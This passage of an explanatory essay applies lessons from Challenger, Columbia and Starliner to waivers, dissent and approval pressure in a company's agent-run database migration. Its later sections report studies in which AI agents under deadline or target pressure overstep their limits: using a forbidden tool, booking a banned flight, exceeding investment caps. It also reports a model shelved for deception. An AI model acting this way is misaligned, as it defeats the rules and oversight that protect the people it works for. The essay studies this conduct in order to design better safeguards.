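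Requiring a signature protects a hold only if people can't ask someone else to sign after the first person refuses. On the night before Challenger's launch, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, refused to sign the company's new recommendation to launch. Another Thiokol manager signed it instead. The company should name one person and one deputy who may sign a waiver for the deletion, and if either refuses, the other should not be allowed to sign.

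An exception with an expiry date can still become permanent if renewing it becomes routine. The O-ring constraint came up again before each launch, and Mulloy waived it each time. A waiver should therefore be harder to renew than to obtain. The company could let the head of operations waive a criterion once, for one migration, and require the chief executive to sign a second waiver of the same criterion. After that, it would have to fix the problem or openly change the criterion.

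No controlled study has compared waivers with and without these conditions. The evidence for the conditions comes mainly from accidents in which they were missing or weak, and investigators rarely study waivers that did no harm.

### Technical authority and formal dissent

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that an independent engineering authority, with no responsibility for schedule or cost, control technical requirements and all waivers to them. At NASA today, specialists in engineering, safety and medicine hold this kind of authority, and programme managers do not control their funding.

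NASA also has a procedure called formal dissent, which lets someone who thinks a decision is seriously wrong have it reviewed at the next level of management. Both sides set out the facts they agree on and their positions, and the dispute can go up as far as the administrator. Boisjoly had no comparable route in 1986. He could only argue with his own managers, and the warning went no higher than Mulloy's manager.

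Both protections existed when Starliner flew. Investigators still found that overly optimistic presentations by strong personalities discouraged dissent, and one interviewee said opposing them felt like "pushing a rock uphill". According to NASA, the safety panel listed technical authority among the factors behind the agency's biggest challenges in its report for 2025.

The reforms may still have helped, since NASA eventually decided against putting the astronauts back on Starliner. But people can evidently still suffer for dissenting, even when they have a right to do so. The reforms after Columbia may also have been too narrow. In observations published by SpaceRef, a group of reviewers wrote that NASA's leaders had concentrated on 15 specific recommendations and missed chances to address recurring faults in how the organisation behaved.

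For the migration, the company could give the authority to someone outside both the sales department and the migration project, such as the head of information security. Any employee could send that person a short written objection, and the deletion would wait until the employee had a written answer. A small firm with nobody independent enough could ask an outside database consultant to sign, provided the consultant's fee does not depend on finishing by Monday.

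### What the approver answers for

The best evidence on how targets affect approvers comes from banking. In *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (2014), Agarwal and Ben-David studied a large US bank that switched some of the staff who approved small-business loans from fixed salaries to pay that depended on how much they lent. Compared with colleagues whose pay had not changed, their approval rate rose by roughly 31%, and defaults on their loans rose by roughly 28%.

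This is stronger evidence than the accident reports because it has a comparison group. But the new pay rewarded loan officers for finding customers as well as for approving loans, and a bonus is a different kind of pressure from a manager's fear of missing a launch date.

The company should leave migration dates and numbers out of the database head's performance targets. It should not reward refusals either, since that would give the reviewer a reason to stop safe work. It could instead use the practice holds with planted faults to assess whether the reviewer examined the evidence.

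The approver should not have to explain a delay to customers. If the head of sales wants to know why the website is late, someone senior to both of them should answer. But an approver who never feels the effects of a delay may be too cautious. The loss formula can help, since both sides have to write down what a day's delay is worth to use it.

### Making it cheap to try again

People find it easier to stop if they can soon try again. During the Challenger teleconference, Mulloy complained that Thiokol's 53°F minimum could keep NASA from launching until April. Florida is often warmer than that in January, so the wait might have been only days, but Mulloy was weighing the danger against a delay of several months.

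Before the live run, the company can make a refusal less disruptive by booking a second evening for the deletion, keeping the old tables readable and preparing a message telling customers about a delay. If stopping only means trying again on Wednesday, people will probably spend less time arguing about 40 customers.

However, attempts that are easy to schedule can multiply, as they did with Starliner. Isaacman said NASA did not want to repeat the past by setting "endless target launch dates". In June 2026 the agency still had no firm date for Starliner's next flight, which will carry no crew, according to Spaceflight Now (2026). The company could apply the same rule on a smaller scale by using the spare evening after one refusal and, after a second, setting no new date until someone has found and fixed the cause.

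### Counting the overrides where others can see them

If NASA had posted a running count of launch-constraint waivers, the managers above Mulloy would have seen the O-ring count reach six. They might have asked about it, though nobody can know whether that would have changed the decision.

A count can also mislead. The safety office's 99% estimate for the foam used a count that left out known losses and ignored flights without usable pictures. A search of old images ordered by the Board found two more losses that NASA had missed. Counting how often a checklist is used also doesn't show whether it works. Ontario hospitals reported using the surgical checklist in at least 98% of operations, but deaths did not measurably fall.

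The company should therefore count overrides from the gateway's own records, not from forms that staff fill in. Each month it could publish how often someone passed a hold with an unmet criterion, which criterion it was, who signed and what happened afterwards. Counting only the overrides that caused harm would repeat the mistake NASA made with the foam, because an override that ends well looks like evidence that the rule is too strict.

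### Pressure on the people who approve an agent's work

Someone who supervises agents is more likely to feel schedule pressure from a screen showing 60 approval requests waiting and an average delay of four hours than from an angry phone call. If managers judge the reviewer by that delay, the reviewer can reduce it fastest by approving requests.

Some systems approve a request automatically if nobody answers in time. This reverses the burden of proof, because the action goes ahead unless someone objects before the deadline. Reviewers can answer easy requests in seconds, so the requests approved this way will also include many of the difficult ones. Treating an expired request as refused, as with the deletion, avoids both problems. If the queue is too long, the company should reduce the number of requests or add reviewers rather than shorten the time limit.

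A user who clicks "don't ask again" is in effect granting a waiver with no expiry date, and that user is also the person who wants the work finished. Such bypasses are already common among users of coding agents. A company could make each one expire after a week and include it in the published count.

Output targets add to the pressure. Suppose managers expect each team to complete ten migrations a month because agents made that possible last month. A team that stops one migration then misses its target, even if the stop saved the company's data. Managers should count a migration stopped for a good reason toward the target.

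### Agents that have a deadline or target of their own

Agents can also break rules when a task becomes hard to finish. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave models simulated tasks with two tools: a safe one that always returned an error and a harmful one that worked. They warned the models in the instructions not to use the harmful tool, then added six kinds of pressure, including shorter time limits, financial losses and scarce resources. A model that behaved well would report that it could not finish the task.

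All six kinds of pressure made models more likely to choose the harmful tool. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 79.0%, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest. The score for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tool a harmless name but kept the same description and warning. A company therefore can't assume that an agent will recognise a dangerous shortcut from what it does.

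In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave agents tasks in which a goal directly conflicted with a rule. In one, the agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 am without using air travel. It found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, so it booked a flight "as an exception". When the request was not worded urgently, the agent told the user that no permitted route existed.

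The table shows the share of rules that agents followed. In one variant, the agent had to check its own plan for violations before acting. In another, the part of the system that made the plan did not see the urgent messages or the failed attempts.

| Model | Low pressure | High pressure | High pressure, checking its own plan | High pressure, planner shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 55% | 53% | 56% |
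| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 47% | Not tested | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% | 33% | 33% | 35% |

Asking the agent to check itself did not help. Shielding the planner helped Gemini noticeably and the other two very little. GPT-4o reached its goal 69% of the time under pressure, up from 61%, which suggests that breaking the rules helped it. But Jiang and Tang designed the high-pressure tasks so that the goal clashed with the rules, so the results do not isolate the effect of a deadline.

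A performance target can lead an agent to break a rule even when nobody uses urgent language. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on 828 business decisions. In some cases, the models managed investments under a limit on how much they could put into a risky asset. All eight refused every time the user explicitly asked them to exceed the limit. When they were given only a target for returns, two models exceeded the limit in more than 90% of their actions, and two others did so in more than 30%.

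Across all the business decisions, however, six of the eight models broke rules more often when a user asked them to than when they had only a target. The investment result still matters for testing agents, because a test of only improper requests would have found nothing wrong.

Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 rounds with a target that kept rising, and compared them with agents whose target stayed the same. Some agents that obeyed the rules at first began to break them as the target rose. A short trial of the migration agent could miss such a change.

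These experiments used simulated tasks and did not include the newest models, which may behave better or worse. They are good evidence that pressure can change what an agent does, but not of how often that would happen in a real migration.

The company can leave the Monday deadline out of the agent's instructions, since the agent does not need it to convert tables. It can also tell the agent that stopping with an accurate report counts as success. Neither measure is reliable enough to protect the old tables, so the gateway should refuse the deletion until the hold is complete, whatever the agent concludes about urgency.

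### Two costly refusals by AI companies

Two decisions in late 2026 show AI developers accepting a delay at a much larger scale. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

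This resembles a "no-go" at a hold because the company had planned a release date and the model failed a test. It is unclear from the reports whether OpenAI had set the passing mark beforehand, or whether anyone independent of the release schedule had to agree.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed a training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. It is closer to slack added to the schedule than to a hold triggered by a failed criterion. Because Amodei announced it publicly, shortening it would be embarrassing, which gives it some protection from schedule pressure. But he also answers for the company's results, and if the work is unfinished in January, the company will have to decide whether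 to extend the delay.

Both decisions concern whole models rather than single workflows, and the executives who made them can move a release date. The head of the database team may have an hour to decide about 40 missing customers and doesn't control the launch date. A company that wants the team head to be able to say no at that hold has to agree in advance that the date will move.
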